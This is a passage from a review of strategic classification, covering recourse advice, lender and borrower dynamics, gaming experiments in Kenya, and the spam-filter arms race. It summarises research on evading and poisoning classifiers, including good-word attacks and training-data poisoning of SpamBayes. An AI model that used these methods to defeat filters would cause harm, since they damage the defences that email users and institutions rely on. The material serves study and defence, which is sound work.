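Each cycle stays the same size, which depends on the starting point, so a small change to the equations could turn the cycles into spirals that shrink or widen. The cycles occur only when the share of good users is below 0.83. Most starting points lead to the outcome where everyone adapts or improves, but users are better off in the cycles because good users get their loans without extra effort.

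### When the advice defeats itself

Couto and colleagues assume that following a lender's advice makes people better borrowers and always gets them accepted, but widely followed advice can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favours people with a master's degree in software engineering and people who are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The company could advise a refused applicant to get the degree or to be more active on GitHub.

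The degree teaches skills, so later models will probably still reward it. But applicants can use tools that generate GitHub activity automatically. If many do, the retrained model may give that activity no weight and reject the people who followed the advice.

König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if a model refitted on any mix of old and new data still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after following it. They compare three ways of choosing advice:

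- *Counterfactual explanations* find the smallest change in an applicant's features that would reverse the decision.
- *Causal recourse* finds the cheapest action likely to reverse it, allowing for how features affect each other.
- *Improvement-focused recourse* finds the cheapest action likely to make the applicant qualified.

The first two methods often recommend changing symptoms of skill rather than its causes, and in simulations their advice often became invalid. Improvement-focused advice remained valid under a wide range of conditions. But König and colleagues also show that even advice to change a real cause can fail if the choice of action depends on a symptom.

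If places are limited, even honest improvement can invalidate the advice. Suppose a college has 100 places, its cut-off is 70 points, and it advises refused applicants to reach 70. If 40 of them do, 140 people qualify for 100 places, and 40 must miss out. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, points out that this happens even if the scoring model never changes. Jabbari proposes choosing who receives advice and setting target scores that allow for the rise in the cut-off. Personal targets can make the advice more reliable, but applicants then need more effort to follow it.

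*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) instead trains a system to give advice that should stay valid for a chosen period while other people follow it and reapply. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) warns that cautious advice, designed to satisfy many decision-makers, can favour standard routes, such as formal degrees, over self-teaching.

### Faster lenders and smaller markets

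Couto and colleagues model retraining as lenders moving towards whichever threshold currently earns more. A constant, r, sets how fast lenders adapt relative to users. Changing r affects which stable outcome the populations reach, but not which outcomes are stable.

With 85% good users, a gain of 20 per repaid loan and no recourse, raising r from 1 to 5 increases the share of starting points that lead to the lenient outcome from 30% to 52%. Lenders earn 17 − 7.5 = 9.5 per applicant in the lenient outcome, compared with 17 in the strict one, because they lend to every faker.

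The payoffs may explain why speed matters. While many good users haven't adapted, strict lenders lose business by refusing them. Fast lenders become moderate before good users have time to adapt. Slower lenders stay strict long enough for good users to adapt, and strict lending then becomes the better policy.

Zrnic and colleagues found that when an institution updates faster than its users, the users lead, and both sides can end up better off. In their model, Couto and colleagues found that faster lenders more often end up worse off, and they suggest that the difference may come from modelling a whole population of lenders instead of one.

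The replicator equation also assumes infinitely large populations, while a real market may have ten lenders. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) therefore models 300 lenders and users. At each step, a lender or user compares its payoff with that of another of the same kind. The higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. With the settings used, a lender copies a competitor that earns 20 more about 60% of the time, and one that earns 20 less about 40% of the time. Occasionally, a lender or user switches strategy at random.

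With 100 lenders, 100 good users and 100 bad users, the results match the earlier ones. With perfect detection of faking, the populations spend nearly all their time in the best outcome. But with only 10 lenders and 290 users, they spend about 14% of the time in the outcome where lenders are strict, good users adapt and bad users fake.

This happens because chance matters more in a small market. When everyone else is in the best outcome, a strict lender earns 15 less per applicant than a moderate one. The standard formula for such models still gives a single strict lender about a 2% chance of being copied until all ten lenders are strict. With 100 lenders, the chance is practically zero. Once all lenders are strict, good users have to adapt. Bad users go back to faking, because strict lenders refuse them either way and faking wastes less effort. A moderate lender would then earn no more than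 a strict one, so only chance can bring moderate lending back.

Having fewer lenders can be better for users. When moderate lenders can't detect faking and 80% of users are good, the strict outcome is most common with about 30 lenders, and less common with either more or fewer. A new policy takes over a small market more easily, but a small market also has fewer lenders to try one.

The follow-up doesn't test whether the recourse cycles persist when chance is included. Its method couldn't show such cycles, because it assumes new strategies appear so rarely that each population almost always uses a single one.

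### Models that label their own training data

Unlike the lenders above, many institutions don't learn what each policy earns them, and asking experts to judge thousands of applications is expensive. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study an institution that saves money by letting its current model label most of the new training data.

Each year, applicants respond to the previous year's model. Their changes are real improvements, so someone with better features is more likely to be qualified. The institution labels the applicants with the model's decisions, adds them to its data along with a few records labelled by people, and retrains on everything it has collected.

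In one illustration, the data start with four people, two of them qualified. Four new applicants improve their features, and the model accepts them all. Only three are qualified, but the institution records all four as qualified. It also adds two records labelled by people, one qualified and one not. Seven of the ten records are now labelled qualified, up from half, and the retrained model accepts more people.

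Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every year. The rate approaches 100% if people label a small enough share of the data. In their experiments, people labelled 100 records for every 2,000 the model labelled, and the acceptance rate kept rising over 15 rounds of retraining.

Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall. As the model becomes more lenient, fewer people need to improve to be accepted, and those who still do can improve less. Xie and Zhang prove that this share falls after the first response if, for example, features are evenly spread and the chance of being qualified rises linearly with them. The share never falls below its level before anyone responded to the model.

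Under the same conditions, the gap between the acceptance rate and true qualification depends on how people label the data. If their labels are accurate or too generous, the gap widens. If their labels are too harsh, the gap narrows at first because the model's growing leniency offsets the harshness, but it may widen again later. Simulations based on German credit records showed similar trends, and the trends roughly held in another credit dataset that violated the theory's assumptions.

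If the acceptance rate reaches 100%, the loop settles, but nobody then has a reason to improve, and true qualification returns to its original level.

Xie and Zhang's remedy is to assign each applicant's label at random, based on the model's estimate of their chance of being qualified. If the estimate is 60%, the institution records the applicant as qualified with a probability of 60%, rather than always doing so because they passed the threshold. This stops the drift but preserves any bias in the human labels, so if people underrate one of two otherwise identical groups, that group stays at a disadvantage. The original method eventually removes the disadvantage, but only because it ends up accepting everyone.

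These results apply less to a bank that learns which of its borrowers default, since it can replace the model's labels with real outcomes. They also assume that nobody fakes. Applicants who faked would be accepted and recorded as qualified without improving, so the gap would probably be wider.

### Users who leave or switch

Users can also respond to a model by leaving. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) consider a service whose users want accurate predictions, such as good recommendations. Groups that get above-average accuracy grow as satisfied users invite their friends, and other groups shrink.

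If the service never retrains, the group it serves best eventually takes over. Average accuracy rises, but only because the remaining users are easier to predict. If the service always deploys the most accurate model for its current users, a mixed population may persist, but if one group gets slightly larger, the model fits it better and it grows further. Only single-group populations are stable, and the starting mix helps decide which group survives.

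The errors of ordinary training methods can let groups coexist. Saig and Rosenfeld trained a neural network on handwritten digits, some of them mislabeled. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones. The network was most accurate, at 80.4%, when both groups were present, and this mix was stable.

In another test, the groups were ordinary photographs and their mirror images. An equal mix gave 93.5% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for either group alone, but the mix was unstable. The service can stabilise such a mix by giving the smaller group extra weight in training. For example, if one group has grown to 60%, the service trains as if that group made up 40%.

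The theory doesn't predict how long a group takes to disappear, and it leaves out other reasons for people to stay. It also assumes that users want the model to be right, which isn't true of a fraudster.

Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, study users who want to be accepted whether or not they deserve it. These users can't change their features, but they can choose among several services, and each service has data only on the users who choose it. Undeserving users therefore move to whichever service will accept them. This is a simple form of *displacement*, in which abuse moves from a defended channel to a less defended one.

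In the paper's smallest example, two banks judge applicants on two features, each either high or low. Honest applicants are high on both. Bank A accepts anyone who is high on the first feature, and bank B accepts anyone who is high on the second. Fraudsters who are high on only one feature therefore go to the bank that checks that feature.

Bank A retrains on the applicants it has seen. All of them are high on the first feature, and only the second feature separates the honest ones from the fraudsters, so A adopts B's old rule. B adopts A's old rule for the same reason. The fraudsters then swap banks, and the cycle repeats forever.

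The cycle ends if the banks keep their old data. After one swap, each has seen both kinds of fraudster and learns to require both features. Shekhtman and Dean prove that if services retain any amount of memory of past data, they reach a point in finite time where none accepts a bad user or refuses a good one who uses it. In a simulation with five banks and data on real and forged banknotes, forgeries kept moving back and forth between two banks when the banks retrained only on the latest data. With memory, no bank accepted the forgeries after four rounds.

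This guarantee requires that some available model can classify everyone correctly, and that a service changes its model only when it has a reason to. Memory also helps only if the labels are right. Xie and Zhang's institution keeps all its data too, but those data include the model's mistakes.

### Tactics that nobody listed

Every model in this section assumes a fixed list of strategies that users can choose from. In the replicator equation, a strategy's growth is proportional to its current share, so a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero. The random switches in the finite model reintroduce only strategies already on the list. Shekhtman and Dean say their model covers banks learning about forgeries already in circulation, and that new forgery techniques are a different problem.

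This limits what the models can show about escalation. In Couto and colleagues' model, faking always subtracts 1 from a user's payoff, improving always subtracts 5, and lenders can't go beyond the "strict" setting. Effort and strictness can rise to these limits but no further, so the populations can only settle or cycle. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that real lenders can set any threshold and that real users differ in how far they are from meeting it.

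Their payoffs can still show what one new tactic might do. Suppose moderate lenders detect all known fakes and the populations have reached the best outcome, with equal numbers of good and bad users. Someone then invents a fake that again costs 1 but that moderate lenders can't detect. Bad users switch to it because it yields 49 and improving yields 45. As it spreads, moderate lenders go from earning 10 per applicant to losing 20, so strict lending takes over and good users have to adapt.

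If moderate lenders later learn to detect the new fake, the populations don't automatically recover. Good users have all adapted by then, so a moderate lender accepts the same people as a strict one and earns no more. Good users therefore keep making the effort to adapt even after the fake has stopped working.

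## Simulations and experiments with people

Simulations that start from real records can repeat retraining many times, but only experiments show how people actually react.

### Real loan records, assumed reactions

Perdomo and colleagues built their credit-scoring simulation on a public dataset from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. They selected 18,357 borrowers so that defaulters made up 45% of the sample. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants can change three: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. The other seven, such as age, stay fixed.

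In each round, the bank fits a logistic regression to the current data and deploys it. Applicants then respond as in the simple model of gaming described earlier, shifting each of the three features from its original value by −ε times its weight. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small, but never settled when ε was large. It settled even at some values above 0.01, the only tested value that met the condition of the convergence theorem.

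The theorem covers very little gaming here. Perdomo and colleagues scaled every feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so if a feature has a weight of 1 and ε is 0.01, each applicant shifts it by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which no lender would notice. They also ran the simulation with ε = 80, where applicants shift a feature with a weight of only 0.05 by four standard deviations, enough to turn an average borrower into an extreme one. Real borrowers presumably fall somewhere in between, but the loan records can't show where because they don't record how the same borrowers would react to a different model.

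The reaction rule is also unrealistically simple. All the simulated applicants know the model's weights and shift their features by the same amount, and the rule allows fractional changes, such as opening a third of a credit line.

### An attacker who probes each new model

Spammers and fraudsters rarely see a model's weights. They see which of their attempts get through. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, simulated attackers of this kind on cybersecurity datasets. The attack has two stages:

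1. The attacker starts from one example and submits variations on it, searching further out step by step. It keeps those that the classifier passes as legitimate.
2. It blends these accepted examples, adds small random changes and submits the results in bulk.

The classifier's accuracy then drops, and the defender has to notice the drop, obtain correct labels and retrain. Because the accepted examples depend on the deployed model, the attacker has to probe again after the defender retrains. Two defenders with the same data but different models would also face different attacks.

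Defenders have trouble noticing attacks. Labels cost money and often arrive late, as in live fraud detection, so some systems look for changes in unlabelled data instead. An earlier method by Sethi and Kantardzic counted how many cases fell in the region where the classifier was unsure. On ordinary drift, this worked about as well as a method that had every label. An attacker who has studied the classifier can avoid that region by building attacks from examples the classifier already accepts. In the 2018 experiments, conventional detectors with few labels missed the attacks. A system that Sethi and Kantardzic designed to handle attacks detected them, using labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

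If an attacker learns enough to copy legitimate cases exactly, a model retrained on the same features can't tell the two apart, and the defender has to find new features. The same thing happened to the bank whose low-balance applicants all borrowed money to show a high balance. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore suggest that a defender may do better to make evasion slightly easier if this keeps attacks detectable.

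The simulated attacker uses the same method no matter how often the defender retrains. The simulation can therefore show how quickly a defender recovers, but not whether real attackers would work harder, invent something new or give up.

### When some people game much better than others

Retraining is also harder when people differ in their skill at gaming, as the website owners in Frankel and Kartik's model do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates an extreme case in which a policymaker pays 10,000 people according to three behaviours. The first has a true weight of 3 and matters far more than the others, but it is also the easiest to fake. A random half of the population can fake any behaviour ten times as easily as the other half. After each deployment, people adjust fully to the rule, and the policymaker then refits it to the latest data.

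| Rule | Weight on the first behaviour | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| 2nd | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| 3rd | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| 4th | −0.02 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| 1,001st | 3.54 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002nd | 0.30 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Designed to anticipate gaming | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Under the first rule, a skilled gamer adds about 90 points to their score and an unskilled one about 9. The policymaker could subtract the average gain from every score, but each would still be wrong by about 40 points. In the new data, the first behaviour mostly reflects skill at gaming, so the second rule drops it and relies on the other two, which people then fake. The first behaviour becomes informative again, so the third rule uses it again. An engineer who looked only at the training data would see an excellent fit after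 each retraining.

The rule in the last row performs best, although it fits its training data worst. Its weight on the first behaviour is about 0.3, similar to the 1,002nd rule's, but its other weights are small, while the 1,002nd rule's are 2.60 and −2.16.

An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), shows how much old data can help. In a similar simulated population, the policymaker refitted the rule to the data from all past rounds. Three retrainings cut the deployed error from 3,961 to 626, then to 8.4 and 4.4. Progress then slowed, and it took about a thousand rounds to come within 1% of the rule that anticipates gaming, which would take about 19 years at one round a week.

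Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate how much damage gaming can do. Only an experiment can show whether real people differ this much.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that imitated these lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app made weekly payments instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and asked them to keep the app for about 16 weeks. It recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls, but not what anyone said or wrote.

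In the first weeks, participants' payments didn't depend on their behaviour, which gave the researchers a record of natural phone use. The researchers then made simple offers, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to a limit of 250. Offering one US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while offering one cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only about one extra person every two weeks. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour about 2.5 times as easily as one at the 10th, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one in the simulation.

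Real users would learn new tricks over time. To imitate this, the researchers held focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed the methods with participants when they joined.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) to participants it classified as high earners. Other offers rewarded people who appeared intelligent or who used their phones a lot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard rule or to a robust one, which they had designed using measurements of how hard gaming was. They told some participants only the goal, and showed others the exact rule with a calculator to work out their earnings.

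The researchers' estimates of cost imply a best response to the standard rule for income. It can be compared with the average change in what participants did each week:

| Weekly behaviour | Payment for each extra action | Best response | Participants told only the goal | Participants shown the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625¢ | +1 | −7 | +12 |
| Texts sent | −0.395¢ | −11 | +14 | −16 |
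| Texts received | 0.065¢ | +2 | +12 | −12 |

People who knew only the goal moved in the wrong direction on calls made and texts sent. Those who saw the rule moved in the right direction on both, though not on texts received. But all of these changes are less than one and a half standard errors from zero, so the data are about as consistent with people responding perfectly as with people ignoring the offer. The incentive for any one action was also weak, since sending 50 fewer texts earned a participant only about 20 cents.

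Disclosure still made the predictions worse. Averaged over the three goals, the standard rule's typical error rose from $4.00 when the rule was secret to $4.93 when it was disclosed, and the robust rule's rose from $3.80 to $4.31. In the 2025 version of the study, the loss from disclosure is 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. Behaviour could change little on average while error rose clearly if a few participants changed their behaviour a great deal, because this measure of error gives the most weight to the largest mistakes.

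The robust rule still predicted people's incomes poorly. Even before gaming, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in scores on an intelligence test, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Gaming could do more damage in commercial lending, where a good model is more accurate to begin with.

The researchers' model assumes perfect best responses, and its forecasts were wrong in both directions. For income, it predicted an error of $4.66 under the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $3.87. Over all three goals, it predicted $4.34, but the actual error was $4.93. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including academics, staff of the Busara Center and online workers, to predict how participants would react to the simple offers. These forecasters expected more gaming than took place. Their estimates of what each change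 would cost participants correlated well with the measured costs (0.75) but were too low.

In terms of performative prediction, the experiment recorded a few points of a distribution map, which is rare. But it covered people with one phone each and a few dollars at stake. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, notes that borrowers deal with their debts by changing SIM cards or borrowing elsewhere to refinance. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Average costs measured on ordinary phone users are a poor guide to someone like that.

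### Ten hours to improve an application

Even people who see a model's exact weights may misjudge how to respond to them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this with 100 online participants in the United States. Each advised a family member on how to spend ten hours improving a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. The first four hours on a feature added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. The task took about five and a half minutes and paid $16 an hour, and no real college admission depended on the answers.

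| Features and weights | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal | 24 | 1 |

Part of this decline comes from the design. With similar weights, many answers are equally good, including dividing the time evenly. With two unequal weights, the only right answer is eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. Still, participants tended to spend too little time on the most important feature, by about two hours when there were two features and about four hours when there were four. With four features, 18 of the 24 participants also spent time on the least important one, which should have received none.

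Ebrahimi and colleagues describe this pattern with a formula that psychologists use for misjudged probabilities:

perceived weight = exp(−(−ln(true weight))^γ).

This form applies to the first feature on the list. When γ is 1, people see the weight correctly, and a lower γ means a stronger bias. The researchers estimate that γ was at most 0.64 for participants who saw two unequal features. Suppose the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, for which the best split is eight hours and two. With γ = 0.64, the larger weight looks like 0.64, and the best split appears to be six hours and four. The average participant chose about 5.9 and 4.1.

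With those weights, the best plan raises the score by 25 points and the average participant's plan raises it by 23.6. A large error in effort can therefore make little difference to the score, and that difference matters only to applicants close to the cut-off.

When people misread a classifier's weights, their gaming can be better or worse for the institution than expert gaming. The mistakes help if they lead unqualified people to waste their effort. But Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that they can hurt if the people who fall short because of them are mostly qualified. In one of their examples, the institution is worse off even though it knows how people misread the weights and chooses its classifier accordingly.

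The same bias would affect retraining, although the study didn't test this. Suppose a bank raises one of its main weights from 0.5 to 0.75. With γ = 0.64, applicants see it rise from 0.45 to 0.64, about three-quarters of the true change. If their gaming depends on the weight they perceive, the bank will over-correct less, and retraining that would have caused ever larger swings might settle. But people perceive a new feature's weight of 0.05 as about 0.13 and overreact to it, which could destabilize a model that keeps adding and dropping minor features.

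### Listeners who steer a recommender

Unlike loan applicants, users of a music service want the model to be right about them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether such users also adapt to the algorithm. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

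Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told a third group nothing about the algorithm.

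People who believed likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who believed listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure. The player chose every song at random, so these differences came from people's beliefs about the algorithm, not from the songs it played.

Some participants may have taken the description of the algorithm as an instruction to press the buttons. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, partly because the prospect of recommendations also changed behaviour. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they deliberately steer their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignore songs they like so that they don't get too many similar ones, and others keep separate accounts for different moods.

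A platform therefore gets different data from the same person, with the same tastes, under different algorithms. If it announces that likes now count for more, it will get more likes, which an engineer could easily mistake for greater enjoyment. The reaction can also make the data more useful, since people press the buttons to express their tastes more clearly. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because nobody trained a recommender on the results.

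### How many rounds each study covers

Users and models repeatedly adapt to each other only in the simulations. In the three experiments, people reacted to a model or to a description of one, and the model did not change afterward.

| Study | Who reacts | What they know about the model | How often it is refitted to their reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdomo and colleagues | Simulated borrowers | Exact weights | Every round |
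| Sethi and Kantardzic | Simulated attackers | Results of their own probes | After each detected attack |
| Björkegren and colleagues, simulation | Simulated recipients of payments | Exact weights | Up to 1,001 times |
| Björkegren and colleagues, Kenya | 1,557 phone owners | Only the goal, or exact weights | Once for the robust rule, never for the standard one |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 100 online participants | Exact weights | Never |
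| Cen and colleagues | 657 listeners | Which signals count for more | Never |

A single round can't distinguish settling from escalation. In the earlier example of a bank that over-corrects, the three paths were identical after the first retraining and separated only at the second. If reactions follow a straight line, two retrainings are enough to predict the later ones, but if people are still learning, an experiment needs more rounds.

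People can also react differently after longer exposure. Björkegren and colleagues cite Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's study of fish vendors in Chile, where the authorities were enforcing a ban on selling an endangered fish. Stricter enforcement gave vendors more chances to learn how it worked, and they became better at evading it. An experiment that gives people five minutes with a bar chart or a music player leaves no time for this kind of learning.

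The Kenyan app would have suited a longer test. It already gave participants a new challenge every week for about four months, so the researchers could have refitted the rule each week for half of them and kept it fixed for the other half.

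## The record of email spam and spam filters

Spammers and email filters have been adapting to each other since the late 1990s, far longer than any experiment in the previous section lasted. Several archives hold many years of spam received at particular addresses, and old versions of some filters survive, so researchers can reconstruct part of this history.

### How a filter scores words

Early filters looked for features that a programmer had noticed, such as a subject line in capitals. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a filter that learns from word counts instead. Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and calculated for each word the probability that a message containing it is spam. For a new message, the filter combines the fifteen word probabilities furthest from 50%. If the result is above 90%, it treats the message as spam.

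The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. A word with a spam probability of 97% has odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, and one with a probability of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. The filter multiplies the odds as if the words were independent. Suppose a message contains only these two words, and the spammer adds innocent words with a spam probability of 1%, the lowest Graham's filter allows. Each innocent word divides the odds by 99.

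| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| Two suspicious words | 3,201 to 1 | 99.97% |
| The same, plus one innocent word | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| The same, plus two innocent words | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

Two innocent words are enough to get this message delivered, but retraining soon removes the advantage. Suppose an innocent word appears in 40 of the 4,000 legitimate messages and in no spam. Graham's formula counts appearances in legitimate mail twice to reduce the risk of blocking wanted messages, so the 40 count as 80. If spammers put the word in only 2% of their next 4,000 messages, that is also 80, and retraining on those messages raises the word's spam probability to 50%. The word then no longer affects the odds, and the message scores 99.97% again.

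Graham had two reasons to expect this kind of filter to last. First, a misspelling meant to fool a filter soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Second, the words that best indicate legitimate mail differ from person to person. In Graham's own mail, the name of the programming language Lisp worked almost like a password, and a spammer could not know that. The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 of Graham's spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. Graham predicted that if filters became good enough, spammers would stop sending spam.

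### Innocent words, poisoned data and pictures

*"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) reports that spammers were breaking up suspicious words with punctuation or invisible formatting code, so that people could read them but simple filters couldn't detect them. In response, filters stripped out the disguise and counted it as evidence of spam. Spammers were also padding their messages with ordinary English words and nonsense words.

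Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many extra words spammers would have to add to get half of their blocked messages past a filter. They trained two kinds of statistical filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better, with 112 needed against one filter and 149 against the other. Spammers who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 29 or 9 words, depending on the filter, but finding those words took more than 60,000 tests.

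Lowd and Meek added words to spam until it got through the filters, then retrained the filters on messages that included this spam. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. After retraining, the amount blocked was within 1.4% of what it had been before any attack. But this was a single round, in which the simulated spammer never looked for new words. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists of words.

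*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews tests of whether adding words to spam defeats statistical filters, and notes that companies' opinions matched the products they sold. Two firms that sold other kinds of filter said it did, while a firm that sold a statistical filter said it had little effect. In Graham-Cumming's own 2004 test, adding random words got only 0.04% of messages through. The attack worked when each message contained a remote image that let the sender see whether it had arrived, though finding the right words took 10,000 messages to one person. Email programs can block this feedback by not loading remote images.

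Attackers can also corrupt filters that retrain on incoming mail. If a filter trains on messages full of ordinary words, all labelled as spam, it will start to block legitimate mail, and its owner may then switch it off. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory test in which controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the popular filter SpamBayes useless to most people. However, the attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained at least six times as much text as all the original messages together. As one defence, Nelson and colleagues propose measuring how each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and leaving out any that would lower it.

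Graham-Cumming tried to corrupt a filter in the opposite direction, so that it would let more spam through. The attack took 341,700 extra messages and got 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. It also relied on the filter retraining on its own decisions without correction, as the institution does in Xie and Zhang's model. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

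Companies that run large filters still take poisoning seriously. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, names skewing the training data as the most common kind of poisoning observed. The security company Kaspersky considers poisoning a far greater danger to one of its filtering models than disguised messages, because outsiders can't interact with that model directly.

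Around 2006, spammers began to put their text in images, which left word-counting filters with no text to analyze. Kaspersky singled out graphical spam in its review of that year, and *The game goes on*, a 2006 conference talk, describes spammers who varied the image at random so that no two copies matched. Filter makers responded with software that extracts the text from images.

Pictures in spam were less common than these accounts suggest. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, found that less than 5% of the spam in a large archive had image attachments in every year from 1998 to 2013. The archive may understate how common they were, because one of its addresses received a flood of near-identical messages in 2006. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) suggest in *Is Email Business Dying?*, an extended version of the study, that pictures stayed rare partly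 because services such as Gmail hid them until the reader asked to see them.

### Separating adaptation from fashion

Spam also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. In April 2003, spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, but the offers soon stopped. Fawcett also describes how a wave of messages asking for help moving money out of Nigeria shrank quickly after police arrested the people responsible. The word "christmas" becomes much more common in spam late in the year. An archive of spam can therefore show that a trick disappeared, but not whether filters were the reason.

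Wang and colleagues analysed 5.1 million messages sent to trap addresses, which exist only to attract spam. The most popular topic changed often after 2004, from software to sex products, medicines and finally fake account notices that imitated social networks. Spammers openly copied fewer people into each message, perhaps because filters had learned to detect long lists of recipients. After 2011, the share of spam with links rose sharply, and by 2013 more than 80% of messages consisted of a single block of text. Graham had predicted that filters would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, and these changes fit the prediction. But Wang and colleagues didn't run any filters, so their data can't show that filters caused the changes.

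Wang and colleagues also infer that spammers' routes became more complicated, because the average number of computers that handled a message rose from two to almost eight. They didn't compare this with legitimate mail, whose routes may also have grown longer.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) examined changes in filters as well as spam by running six versions of SpamAssassin's rules, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. SpamAssassin is a free filter that checks each message against hundreds of rules, adds up points for the rules the message matches, and usually labels it spam if the total reaches five. Guerra and colleagues switched off rules that needed outside information, such as lists of known spammers' addresses, because old copies of those lists no longer existed.

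This design lets researchers change either the spam or the filter while keeping the other fixed. If the 2004 rules match a smaller share of spam from 2006 than from 2004, the spam must have changed, and if the 2007 rules catch a message that the 2004 rules missed, the filter must have changed. The release dates also help show why a tactic declined, because if spammers respond to filters, it should become less common after a rule against it appears, whereas a passing fashion has no particular reason to end then.

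Most tactics declined after SpamAssassin began to detect them. The rules introduced in each version matched less spam after its release, except those in the 2009 version, which was too recent to judge. For over 65% of the spam from 2006, the January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version did. That share fell below 30% for spam from 2007.

Some tactics nevertheless became more common after filters could detect them:

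| Tactic | Year of the release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly forged Microsoft Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name that looks like a numerical address | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
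| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

A forged message number or an invalid date is a flaw in the spammer's software, and correcting it doesn't weaken the sales pitch. Half of the ten surviving tactics Guerra and colleagues list concern the name the sending computer gives when it connects. These odd names may be a side effect of sending spam through hijacked home computers, which spammers would be reluctant to give up.

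The release dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers write rules against tactics that are already common. Guerra and colleagues observe that a kind of spam usually got its own rules only once it exceeded about 10% of the total. A tactic at its peak is likely to decline whether or not anyone writes a rule against it. To test whether the rules caused the decline, researchers would need to compare these tactics with similar ones that were equally common but that no filter detected.

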